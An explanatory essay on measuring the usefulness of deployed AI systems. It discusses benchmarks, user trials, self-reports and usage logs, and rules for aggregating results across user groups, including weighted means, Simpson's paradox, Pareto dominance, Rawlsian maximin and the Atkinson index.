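# Useful to whom, and for what? Evaluating deployed AI systems when users and contexts differ

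## What do evaluators measure when they call an AI system useful?

An AI system is deployed when people outside the team that built it use it for their own purposes. Examples are a chatbot that answers questions from the public, a coding assistant inside a company, and hospital software that flags patients who may be developing sepsis. Besides the trained model, such a system includes an interface, standing instructions, filters, perhaps a search tool, and very often a person who decides what to do with the output.

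Developers evaluate these systems before releasing them, buyers before paying for them, and researchers and regulators for reasons of their own. When any of them calls a system useful, the claim usually rests on one of four measurements:

- accuracy on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers
- the preferences of people who compare or rate the system's answers
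- the outcomes of people in a trial, where some of them get the system and others do not
- usage data, meaning logs of who uses the system, how often and for what

All four are stand-ins for usefulness. The trial comes nearest, and even a trial covers only the outcome that its designers chose to record.

### Usefulness needs a user and a baseline

*Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), an international standard from ISO, defines a related idea, usability, as how far "specified users" can reach "specified goals" with a system effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction in a "specified context of use". Effectiveness means accuracy and completeness. Efficiency is the time, effort, money or material people use relative to what they get, and satisfaction is how well their reactions to the system match their needs and expectations. The standard adds that usability "is not an attribute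 of a product". A dictation program might suit a radiologist in a quiet office but be unusable for a paramedic in a moving ambulance, so under this definition nobody can state how usable it is without saying which of them is using it.

ISO counts users as part of the context of use. For AI systems, it is easier to name users separately and let "context of use" mean the task, the setting, the stakes and the person's alternatives. We include alternatives because the definition of usability contains no comparison. Someone can finish a task accurately, quickly and happily with a new system and still be no better off than with the tool they already had.

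Usefulness, then, is how much better off a person is for using a system on a task in a given setting, compared with what they would otherwise have done. As a subtraction:

$$u = \text{result with the system} - \text{result of what the person would otherwise have done}$$

The difference can be negative. It can also change while the system stays the same, because it falls when a better alternative comes on the market.

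*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines utility as a person's capability after interacting with a system minus a reference level. It treats capability as a list of indicators, such as decision quality, retention and safety, rather than a single number. The reference can be what the person could do before ever using the system, which suits questions about lasting skill, or what the person can do at the same moment without it, which suits questions about immediate help. If a student's essay improves today but their unassisted writing is worse next term, the system would score well against the second reference and badly against the first. Neither reference is quite the realistic alternative, because people without a given AI system usually have some other help, such as a search engine, a colleague or last year's model.

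### How far each stand-in reaches

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that benchmarks are standardised, easy to replicate and cheap to rerun. The usual complaint is about their construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains as whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. This includes whether the score predicts anything in real settings. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports on a systematic review of 445 language model benchmarks, which found that more than half used a contested definition of what they tested, or none at all. Developers had published a little under half without any evidence or argument that the test was valid.

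A medical trial gives an idea of how large the gap between a score and a benefit can be. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three language models or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used internet search or their own knowledge, so the baseline was realistic.

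When given the full scenario directly, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using these models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do. The transcripts partly explain these results. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. Scores on licensing-exam questions about matching topics did not predict how users would do. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may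 well get more information from their users. The size of the gap is therefore probably out of date, though exam scores would not reveal the gap in either case.

Evaluators also measure users' preferences by asking them to choose between two answers, rate a conversation, or report in a survey how much time a tool saved them. Users usually make these judgements before they know how the task turned out, and even experts working on familiar material can be badly wrong. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial at METR in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI allowed or forbidden at random. Afterwards the programmers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but their measured time had gone up by 19%.

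The slowdown finding is now out of date. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for programmers returning from the original trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR thinks the true speedup could be much higher among the people and tasks that selection kept out of the experiment. But METR still cites the gap between programmers' perceived and measured speed as a reason for caution about self-reports, including those in its own surveys.

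Randomised trials measure how an AI system affects people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the basic design, in which researchers randomise people's access to an AI system and compare their performance, behaviour or wellbeing. Randomisation allows researchers to make claims about cause. Without it, employees who adopt an AI tool might improve because they were already more motivated. A trial can still measure the wrong outcome. Completion time is easy to record but may have little to do with the quality of the reasoning, and a trial that runs for an afternoon cannot detect a skill that fades over a year. The guidelines also advise treating a single trial as evidence about one combination of model version, task and participants. Because models change quickly, that combination may no longer be in use by the time the results appear.

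Usage data are plentiful, cheap to collect and cover tasks that no trial designer would have thought of, but the users selected themselves, and the logs don't show what they would have done without AI. People can also use AI heavily and benefit only modestly. METR gives the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard, which would have taken far longer by hand but matters little to the project. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median estimates of the gain in the *value* of their work ran from 1.4 to 2 times. These are also self-reports, with the problem already described, and METR suspects that some of the highest are inflated. The gap between the speed and value estimates is still informative, because a log of completed tasks would track something much closer to speed.

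### From many users to one number

Whichever measurement evaluators choose, they end up with results from many users, tasks or votes, and they usually combine these into an aggregate score. In its commonest form the score is a weighted sum:

$$U = \sum_g w_g u_g$$

Here $u_g$ is the average result for group $g$, and $w_g$ is the group's weight in the total. The weights add up to one. They are often each group's share of the users or test items, but they don't have to be, and choosing them is partly a value judgement.

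A summary figure depends on how it weights tasks, even when nobody states the weights. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyses the data from METR's early-2025 trial and finds that they support both "19% slower" and "24% more hours". The 19% figure comes from a geometric mean, which gives a doubling of time on a ten-minute task the same weight as a doubling on a five-hour task. The 24% figure comes from adding up hours, which gives longer tasks more weight.

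Now suppose that a company updates its system. Results rise by 1 point for 95% of users and fall by 10 points for the remaining 5%. The change in the aggregate score is

$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-10) = 0.45$$

so the score goes up. If the system has a million users, 50,000 of them are now ten points worse off. The small weight dilutes their loss, and quite strongly: the average would start to fall only if each of them lost more than 19 points. There is nothing wrong with the 0.45. It is the gain that a randomly chosen user can expect, and a company that has to ship one version to everybody has good reason to want that number. It just cannot reveal whether anyone lost. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) keeps the two matters apart by computing welfare as a weighted sum of this kind and reserving the word "uplift" for a system that leaves every type of user better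 off than working alone. If one applies the same test to the update, with the old version as the baseline, the update fails it.

Dilution conceals a loss inside a true average. A comparison between two systems can go wrong in a stranger way, when each system's score uses different weights. Take two systems that have each handled 1,000 tasks:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
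| System A | 95 of 100 (95%) | 540 of 900 (60%) | 635 of 1,000 (63.5%) |
| System B | 810 of 900 (90%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 860 of 1,000 (86%) |

System A is better on both easy and hard tasks, but its overall success rate is 22.5 points lower. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which an association between two variables in a population appears, disappears or reverses within its subgroups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives a real case from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the share of known cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group.

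B has the higher overall rate because nine tenths of its tasks were easy, while nine tenths of A's were hard. A's rate is 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 60 = 63.5%, and B's is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86%. If both systems had the same mix of tasks, A would lead by between 5 and 10 points. With half easy and half hard tasks, for example, A would score 77.5% and B 70%. A randomised trial gives both systems approximately the same mix because it assigns tasks without regard to difficulty. Usage logs do not ensure this, because users choose which system gets each task. If people have learned that A copes better with hard problems, they will bring it their hard problems, which will lower its success rate in the logs.

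How often this happens is uncertain. The Encyclopedia cites simulations that put the probability of a full reversal at no more than about 3%, but questions whether their sampling assumptions fit real data. Those assumptions seem especially unlikely to hold where users pick the system to suit the task. Researchers also use the term "Simpson's paradox" loosely. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) studied whether training a language model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The pooled results showed no such effect, but separating the test questions by context revealed significant deterioration in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, but pooling seems to have diluted the harm in one type of context rather than reversed it.

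In both situations an evaluator has to look at the $u_g$ separately before adding them up. Disaggregated evaluation means measuring and reporting a system's results separately for different groups or contexts, which requires someone to decide which groups. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the need with a test set of 90 cases from one group and 10 from another. A system that is right about everyone in the larger group and wrong about everyone in the smaller one is 90% accurate. The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. Their overall accuracies were 87.9% to 93.7%, but their error rates were 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. All three companies released new versions within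 seven months, and *Actionable Auditing* found that the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

Breaking a metric down by group doesn't remove the metric's limits. Accuracy for each group is only indirect evidence of whether anyone in that group is better off. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a face-verification system that lets employees into a workplace. An evaluator can test it on a set of photographs or ask employees and strangers to try to get through the door. The photographs may not match the lighting or head positions at the entrance, and testing on them leaves out any guard who makes the final decision. These differences could affect some groups of employees more than others.

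## Can one system be more useful than another for everyone?

People often rank AI systems as if usefulness were like weight, something a system has no matter who picks it up. Written out as a function, usefulness doesn't work that way:

$$u(s, p, t, c) = R(s, p, t, c) - R(b, p, t, c)$$

Here $R$ is the result that person $p$ gets on task $t$ in setting $c$, $s$ is the system, and $b$ is the person's baseline.

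A weaker claim could still be true. When one person compares systems A and B on the same task in the same setting, the baseline is the same for both and cancels out:

$$u(A, p, t, c) - u(B, p, t, c) = R(A, p, t, c) - R(B, p, t, c)$$

If this difference were positive for every person, task and setting, A would be more useful than B without qualification, even if the size of its lead varied. Some pairs of systems probably come close to this. But a leaderboard ranks every pair, including pairs whose order depends on the user. The baseline still matters when deciding whether to use either system, because A could be more useful than B for everyone but less useful than a search engine for most people.

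### Relative to a person, but not a matter of opinion

Penicillin can cure one patient's throat infection and put another patient, who is allergic to it, in hospital. Whether the drug helps depends on the patient, but it is still a fact about each patient that the doctor or the patient can get wrong. An AI system's usefulness also depends on the user, and the user can be wrong about it. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

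Deciding what counts as a good result involves opinion. One student wants to finish an essay tonight and another wants to learn to write, so the same system can have a different $R$ for each. Once each student has chosen a goal, whether the system helps them reach it is an empirical question.

### The case that rankings depend on the user

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, compared how leaderboards rank language models with how useful the models are to practitioners, the people who build things with them. They took the idea of utility from economics, where it means the benefit a consumer gets from a good. A typical leaderboard ranks models only by their test results. Practitioners also care about a model's size, speed and energy use, and they differ in how much weight they give each.

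Their example compares two models from the time, BERT-Large with 95% accuracy on some task and the smaller BERT-Base with 90%. One practitioner might get more utility from BERT-Large and another from BERT-Base, but a leaderboard ranks BERT-Large first regardless, because it ignores the resources needed to make a prediction. In the extreme case, GPT-3 had the best results on several tasks but was too big for researchers to reproduce. In 2020 they could use it only through an interface with restricted access, so it was of no use to practitioners without access.

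Leaderboards also reward an improvement only if it changes a model's rank. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky imagine a task on which two simple baselines score 78% and 81% and the leading model scores 92%. Some practitioners would be happiest with a lightweight model that scores about 85%, but the leaderboard gives developers little reason to build one. They conclude that no ranking can satisfy everyone, and recommend that leaderboards publish costs alongside accuracy so that users can weigh them and re-rank the models for themselves.

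This conclusion is a little stronger than its argument supports. The paper assumes that a practitioner's utility never falls when one desirable property improves and everything else stays constant. Under that assumption, if one model is better than another on every property, no practitioner has a reason to prefer the worse one. So the argument rules out a complete ranking that suits everyone, but practitioners can still agree about particular pairs of models.

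Validity theory, which psychologists developed to work out what test scores can support, also ties a score to its use. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity belongs to what people take a score to mean and what they do because of it, and is "not a property of the test." A history exam written in difficult prose might measure historical knowledge well among good readers but give poor readers scores that are too low. Messick thought that whether a score means the same thing across groups and settings would always be an empirical question. Even when there is good general evidence about a test, he thought, someone using it may need further evidence that it is relevant and useful in their setting.

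Michael Kane, another validity theorist, proposed that anyone using a score should spell out the inferences that lead from the score to its use. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) does this for machine learning benchmarks. An evaluator might start from a chatbot's score on a set of tax questions and infer how it would do on new questions of the same kind, then on other tax benchmarks, then on tax advice in general. The last step is a decision, such as offering the chatbot to the public. Each step has its own conditions. For the decision, the rule that turns scores into actions has to reflect utility, be fair across subgroups and not harm the wider system.

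Kane held that strong evidence for one step can't make up for weak evidence at another. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) adds that in AI, different groups often produce the evidence for each step in separate studies, so the steps may not connect. For instance, one team might test a model's accuracy while another runs a user trial with an older version. A could still be more useful than B for everyone, but that claim needs evidence that each step holds and that the steps connect, and a benchmark score supplies only the first part of that evidence.

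### The case for a single ranking

Benchmarks for different kinds of work mostly put models in the same order, which suggests that rankings don't depend heavily on the task. Even Freiesleben and Zezulka, who are cautious about scores, find that rankings hold up well. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, with new pictures, models did about 11% to 14% worse but stayed in the same order.

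The best-known evidence for current language models comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It calculated the rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks, which is 1 if both benchmarks order the models identically and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and still 0.68 across categories. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks put two randomly chosen models in the same order about 77% of the time.

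This agreement is the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI now calculates from 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b))$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ controls how steeply scores rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer then finds the values of $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ that best fit the known scores, in this case 1,324 scores from 179 models. Because different models took overlapping sets of benchmarks, the method can compare two models that never took the same one.

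As long as every $\alpha_b$ is positive, the equation predicts that the model with the higher $C$ will score higher on every benchmark. If the equation were exactly right, no model could beat another on one benchmark and lose to it on a different one. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number doesn't fully capture capability, and say they chose one for simplicity. Even so, it accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores.

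Other researchers have found the same thing with different data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, and one factor explained 75% of the variance. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that two dimensions are enough to predict missing scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. The first orders the models by general capability, and the second separates the benchmarks by subject. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), an index built from a different set of benchmarks correlated at 0.95 with Epoch's.

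Some of the remaining disagreement may come from how developers prepare their models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, ranked models differently at first but much more similarly once every model had practised the type of task. This supports the idea of a common underlying ability. But users get the model as the developer ships it, so differences in preparation could still matter to them.

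How much the general factor helps someone choose a system depends on which systems they are comparing. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide span of release dates tend to correlate more strongly. One such benchmark includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those two in the same order. The general factor is therefore a good reason to expect a much newer model to do better at nearly everything, but it is much less informative about leading models released around the same time. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 was 1.05 units above the original GPT-4, while the ten best models of late 2025 were all within about 0.2 units of each other.

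Among models that close together, the ranking does change with the topic. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed about three months of votes from 2025 on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. They sorted the prompts by topic and compared each topic's ranking with the overall one. The correlation was over 0.93 for home maintenance but 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. Another model, minimax-m1, was 19th overall and first in maths.

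At least some of these crossings follow a pattern. After removing the general factor from its data, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second, much smaller dimension on which Anthropic's Claude models scored high. Models that scored high on it tended to be strong at tasks where a model acts as an agent and weak at vision and maths. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude, including recent ones, did better at software engineering than their general index would predict, though the shortfall in maths may be shrinking.

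Whether one model is better for everyone also depends on the type of task. *DEPART* (2026) divides the variation in multilingual test scores among models, benchmarks and languages. In language understanding, the model alone accounted for 66.7% of the variation, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. In language generation, the pairing of model and benchmark accounted for 46.3%. That pairing typically shifted a score by about 12 points, twice the typical difference between one model and the average model. The pairing of model and language accounted for 7% to 9% in both types of task, so the language a person uses can affect which model is best for them, but the effect is usually small.

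Researchers also disagree about what the general factor is. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it is often a stand-in for a model's size. Epoch's post on Claudiness contrasts a "deep" world, where one underlying ability drives performance everywhere and raising it improves the model at everything, with a "contingent" world, where abilities are separate and scores rise together only because developers pay to improve all of them. Existing benchmarks would look much the same in either world, and the post treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent one. The difference matters most to people with unusual tasks. They would benefit from the next model in a deep world, but in a contingent world they might have to wait until a developer decides that their task is worth the money.

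The larger gap in the evidence is that hardly any of it involves users. These analyses compare models across benchmarks and leave out the person $p$ in the usefulness function. Studies rarely combine technical performance with human-centred evaluation. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a review of 84 papers in which 83% covered the first, 30% the second and only 15% both. One exception is HUMAINE, a leaderboard that records who its voters are and whose rankings shift with their age.

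### When no weights are needed

Economists have a way of finding the comparisons that everyone can accept. System A Pareto-dominates system B if it is at least as good for every person and context and better for at least one. In this made-up example, the numbers are the percentage of tasks that each user completes correctly:

| User and task | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse checking drug doses | 92 | 88 |
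| Student revising an essay | 75 | 75 |
| Shopkeeper filing taxes | 81 | 70 |

A dominates B here. Nobody has to decide whether the nurse matters more than the shopkeeper, or whether a point in one row is worth the same as a point in another, because each comparison stays inside its own row. Now swap the shopkeeper's results:

| User and task | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse checking drug doses | 92 | 88 |
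| Student revising an essay | 75 | 75 |
| Shopkeeper filing taxes | 70 | 81 |

The results cross. In a weighted sum, the difference between the systems is

$$U(A) - U(B) = \sum_i w_i (R_{A,i} - R_{B,i})$$

With dominance, none of the brackets is negative, so no choice of weights can put B ahead. In the second table the difference is $4w_{\text{nurse}} - 11w_{\text{shopkeeper}}$, so A is ahead only if the nurse has more than 2.75 times the shopkeeper's weight. No choice of weights is neutral. Even equal weights, which favour B, assume that a point of accuracy on drug doses matters as much as a point on taxes. An evaluator can at least report the 2.75 threshold, so that readers who disagree about the weights can see whether their disagreement would change the ranking.

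Some current models do dominate others. *PerfArena* (2026) compares the code that language models write on measures such as speed, energy use and peak memory, which have no common unit. GPT-6 Astra dominated 11 other models in one set of programming problems and 10 of the 12 others in a second. But it dominated Claude Opus 5.5 in the second set only because peak memory was included. Without that measure, neither model would have dominated the other. The result therefore depends on which measures the evaluator chooses.

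*PerfArena* also treats any difference that isn't statistically significant as a tie. This prevents noise from deciding the outcome, but it weakens the paper's claim that a dominated model is inferior under any weighting. If the test missed a small but real lead that the dominated model has on one measure, a user who cares almost entirely about that measure would be right to prefer that model.

Often no single model is better than all the others at every task. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) compared models using human preferences on coding, maths and following instructions. It eliminated a model only if another was better at all three, which left three models.

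*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) shows that rankings and sets of undominated models are meaningful only among measurements from the same evaluation context. An important part of that context is the harness, the software that gives a model tools and passes the results back. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that general capability explained 73.7% of the variance when eight models all used the same harness. When results from other harnesses were added, the figure fell to 67.1% and a second dimension appeared that reflected the harness. A model that dominates another in a laboratory's harness might not dominate it inside two companies' products.

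Dominance becomes less likely as the list of users and contexts grows. If A had a 95% chance of being at least as good as B in each context, and the contexts were independent, A would be at least as good in all of 20 contexts 36% of the time, and in all of 100 contexts 0.6% of the time. Real results are correlated, which makes dominance more likely than that. Even so, evaluators could establish dominance only for the groups they measured, not for each of a million users, and each group's result is an average that may hide users for whom A was worse.

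### From capability to usefulness

Even if A is more capable than B at every task, A is at least as useful to everyone only if everything else stays constant. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky assume that it does, but often it doesn't.

Cost is the simplest case. Suppose A answers 95% of questions correctly and B answers 90%, but A costs $k$ more per answer. If a correct answer is worth $V$ to the user and a wrong one is worth nothing, A is the better choice only when $0.05V > k$, or $V > 20k$. If A costs two cents more, it is the better choice for a user who values a correct answer at a dollar, but not for one who values it at ten cents. Access restrictions can rule out a system whatever its price. A hospital that isn't allowed to send patient records to an outside company can't use a model that runs only on the developer's servers, however capable it is.

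People also differ in how much of a system's capability they can use. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, most of the models' ability to name a relevant condition did not carry over to users' answers. Some people may also be unable to tell which answer is better. Jung and colleagues found that when only one of two models answered a maths question on LMArena correctly, users chose the correct answer only 74% of the time. Skill can even determine whether a system helps or harms. In a trial with small-business owners in Kenya, an AI adviser improved results for those who had been doing well and worsened them for those who had been struggling.

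Finally, people may change how much they rely on a system as it improves. Suppose B is right 90% of the time, and a careful user checks its answers and corrects half of the errors, so 95% of her final answers are correct. She then switches to A, which is right 94% of the time and seems so dependable that she stops checking. Her accuracy falls to 94%, which leaves her slightly worse off with the more capable system. A colleague who never checked answers benefits from the same switch, because his accuracy rises from 90% to 94%.

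## Which rule should turn many users' results into one score?

When each of two systems is better for some users, an evaluator who wants a single ranking needs a rule for combining the results. Suppose a company can release one of three systems. Its users fall into three groups, and the table gives each group's average result on a common scale from 0 to 100:

| Group | Share of users | System A | System B | System C |
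|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 80% | 90 | 82 | 70 |
| Medium | 15% | 60 | 75 | 70 |
| Small | 5% | 20 | 60 | 70 |

System A is best for the large group, B for the medium group and C for the small one, so no system dominates another. Which system comes first overall depends on the rule, and each comes first under at least one defensible rule.

### The weighted mean

The most familiar rule is the weighted sum, $U = \sum_g w_g u_g$. If each group's weight is its share of users, A scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.05 × 20 = 82.0, B scores 79.9 and C scores 70, so A comes first.

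The best-known theoretical defence of this rule comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who derived it from assumptions about rational choice in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955). Roughly, if individuals and society both follow the standard axioms for choosing under risk, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then social welfare has to be a weighted sum of individual utilities. He also used a thought experiment. Adapted to AI systems, it has someone choose a system before finding out which of its users they will be, with an equal chance of being any of them. Choosing A gives them an 80% chance of 90, a 15% chance of 60 and a 5% chance of 20. The expected result is 82, higher than for B or C.

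Both arguments are about utility, meaning how much an outcome matters to the person, and test scores usually aren't utilities. If going from 20 to 60 helps a user more than going from 60 to 100, someone choosing in ignorance should value the first 40 points more than the second. Harsanyi's arguments would then support averaging the benefits to users, which could rank systems differently from averaging test scores.

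### What a weight can count

Instead of counting each user once, an evaluator could count interactions, use each group's share of the general population, or give more weight to tasks where mistakes do more harm. To compare these weightings, suppose that members of the large group use the system ten times a week, members of the medium group five times and members of the small group twice. The groups make up 60%, 20% and 20% of the general population, respectively. Mistakes are twice as serious for the medium group as for the large group, and three times as serious for the small group as for the large group.

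| What the weights count | Large | Medium | Small | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 80% | 15% | 5% | **82.0** | 79.9 | 70 |
| Interactions | 90.4% | 8.5% | 1.1% | **86.7** | 81.2 | 70 |
| General population | 60% | 20% | 20% | 70.0 | **76.2** | 70 |
| Users × severity | 64% | 24% | 12% | 74.4 | **77.7** | 70 |

Interaction weights suit someone who wants to know how often the system gets a request right. Population weights make more sense for a public service, which is supposed to work for people who haven't used it yet. With weights based on current users, A's mean would rise from 82.0 to 85.3 if everyone in the small group stopped using it, even though no one would be getting a better result.

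If we start by weighting each group by its share of users, then shift weight from the large group to the small one, B overtakes A once the small group has about 9.5% of the total weight.

Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, weight by severity. Their benchmark measures bias in language models, mostly by checking whether a model's output changes with details such as a person's gender, ethnicity or age. Medicine, law, recruitment and mental health get a weight of 3 because harm there can be severe. Education, recommendations and translation get 2, and news summaries and general chatbots get 1. The researchers assigned these tiers by asking whether the harm is reversible, whether it falls on vulnerable people and how quickly it follows. The overall score is

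$$\text{HALF} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_d w_d s_d}{\sum_d w_d}$$

where $s_d$ is the model's fairness score on dataset $d$, from 0 to 1, and $w_d$ is the dataset's weight.

The 3:2:1 ratio applies to individual datasets, so an area's total weight also depends on how many datasets it has. Six of the twelve datasets are in the severe tier, so that tier gets two thirds of the total weight (18 of 27 units). Medicine has two datasets and law has one, so medicine counts twice as much as law even though both are "severe".

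Mekky and colleagues report that severity weighting substantially changes the ranking of eight models, with GPT-4.1 falling from second place to fourth. This seems to be a mistake, because the "unweighted" scores they publish match each model's score on one dataset, BBQ, rather than its average over all twelve. Averaging the twelve published scores puts GPT-4.1 fifth with or without the severity weights, and the weights only swap second place with third and seventh with eighth. The result is therefore weak evidence that severity weighting changes rankings in practice, although the made-up example shows that it can.

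The weights are openly a value judgement. Mekky and colleagues invite users to change them and say that translation should move to the severe tier when it involves patients or legal documents. A hospital choosing a model would probably do better to ignore the total and look at the medical scores.

### The worst-off group

The philosopher John Rawls proposed judging a society's institutions by how well the least advantaged do under them. The corresponding rule for AI systems is maximin, which maximises the minimum:

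$$U_{\min} = \min_g u_g$$

The worst-group result is 20 for A, 60 for B and 70 for C, so C comes first. If two systems tie, Rawls's more specific version compares the second-worst-off groups, then the third, and so on. A system with results of 90, 80 and 70 would therefore beat C.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, set out Rawls's reasoning in order to attack it. Like Harsanyi, Rawls imagined people choosing before they know their place in society, but he thought they would guard against ending up in the worst place, however unlikely that was. He linked this to Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and not only as means. Rawls thought that giving priority to whoever can gain the most would treat the others merely as means.

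Harsanyi thought that nobody could live by maximin. Someone with a dull job offer in New York and an excellent one in Chicago would have to take the dull one because the flight to Chicago might crash, no matter how unlikely the crash was or how much better the Chicago job was. His moral examples have the same structure. In one, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one of them. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Maximin requires giving the drug to the patient with cancer, who is worse off, although the other would gain far more. Harsanyi also argued that denying someone a resource is not the same as using them in Kant's sense. If it were, putting one person's trivial need ahead of another's important one would be an even clearer violation of Kant's principle.

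Under maximin, a small gain for the worst-off group can justify much larger losses for everyone else. Suppose the company has 1,000 users and switches from B to C. The 800 users in the large group lose 12 points each, the 150 in the medium group lose 5, and the 50 in the small group gain 10. That is 10,350 points lost for 500 gained, or about 20 to 1, and the switch would still be right under maximin if the ratio were 1,000 to 1. In a switch from A to B, users lose only about 1.5 points for each point gained.

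Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls's and Harsanyi's set-ups express different moral ideals, and that neither made a technical error in decision theory. Rawls left out probabilities to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi gave everyone an equal chance of being anyone in order to model impersonality.

If that is right, evaluators have to decide which ideal fits their case. One reason to use maximin on an AI system is that users aren't really gambling. Someone in the small group gets 20 from system A every time, and the large group's 90 doesn't compensate them. This matters more for a system that people can't avoid, such as one that processes benefit claims, than for an app they can delete. Ignorance of the odds is a poor reason to use maximin, because the company usually has some idea how large each group is.

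### Between the mean and the minimum

Many people would want to give extra weight to those who are badly served without giving them absolute priority. The Atkinson index, which economists use to measure income inequality, makes the amount of extra weight explicit. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Experimentation*, describe how LinkedIn applied it to experiments on its website. With group shares as weights, the index is

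$$I_\epsilon = 1 - \frac{\left(\sum_g w_g u_g^{1-\epsilon}\right)^{1/(1-\epsilon)}}{\sum_g w_g u_g}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the inequality-aversion parameter. When $\epsilon = 1$ the formula would divide by zero, so the geometric mean $\prod_g u_g^{w_g}$ replaces the numerator. The index is 0 if every group has the same result and rises as results become more unequal.

A system's score is its mean multiplied by $1 - I_\epsilon$. A person with that $\epsilon$ would consider everyone getting this score just as good as the actual, unequal results. For system A with $\epsilon = 1$, the score is $90^{0.8} \times 60^{0.15} \times 20^{0.05} \approx 78.6$. The index is 0.042, so this person would accept a mean 4.2% lower than A's if everyone got the same result.

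| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ($\epsilon = 0$) | **82.0** | 79.9 | 70 |
| $\epsilon = 0.5$ | **80.6** | 79.8 | 70 |
| $\epsilon = 1$ | 78.6 | **79.7** | 70 |
| $\epsilon = 2$ | 72.0 | **79.4** | 70 |
| $\epsilon = 20$ | 23.4 | 69.9 | **70** |
| Worst group ($\epsilon \to \infty$) | 20 | 60 | **70** |

B overtakes A at about $\epsilon = 0.73$ and ranks first until about $\epsilon = 19.9$. C ranks first only above that extreme value because it makes many people much worse off to help the small group.

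Saint-Jacques and colleagues suggest finding a decision-maker's $\epsilon$ by asking them to make trade-offs. In one of their questions, a website is on track for a million sessions a week, and half of the users account for 95% of them. The company could reduce that share to 70%, but total sessions would fall. The decision-maker has to give the lowest total they would accept.

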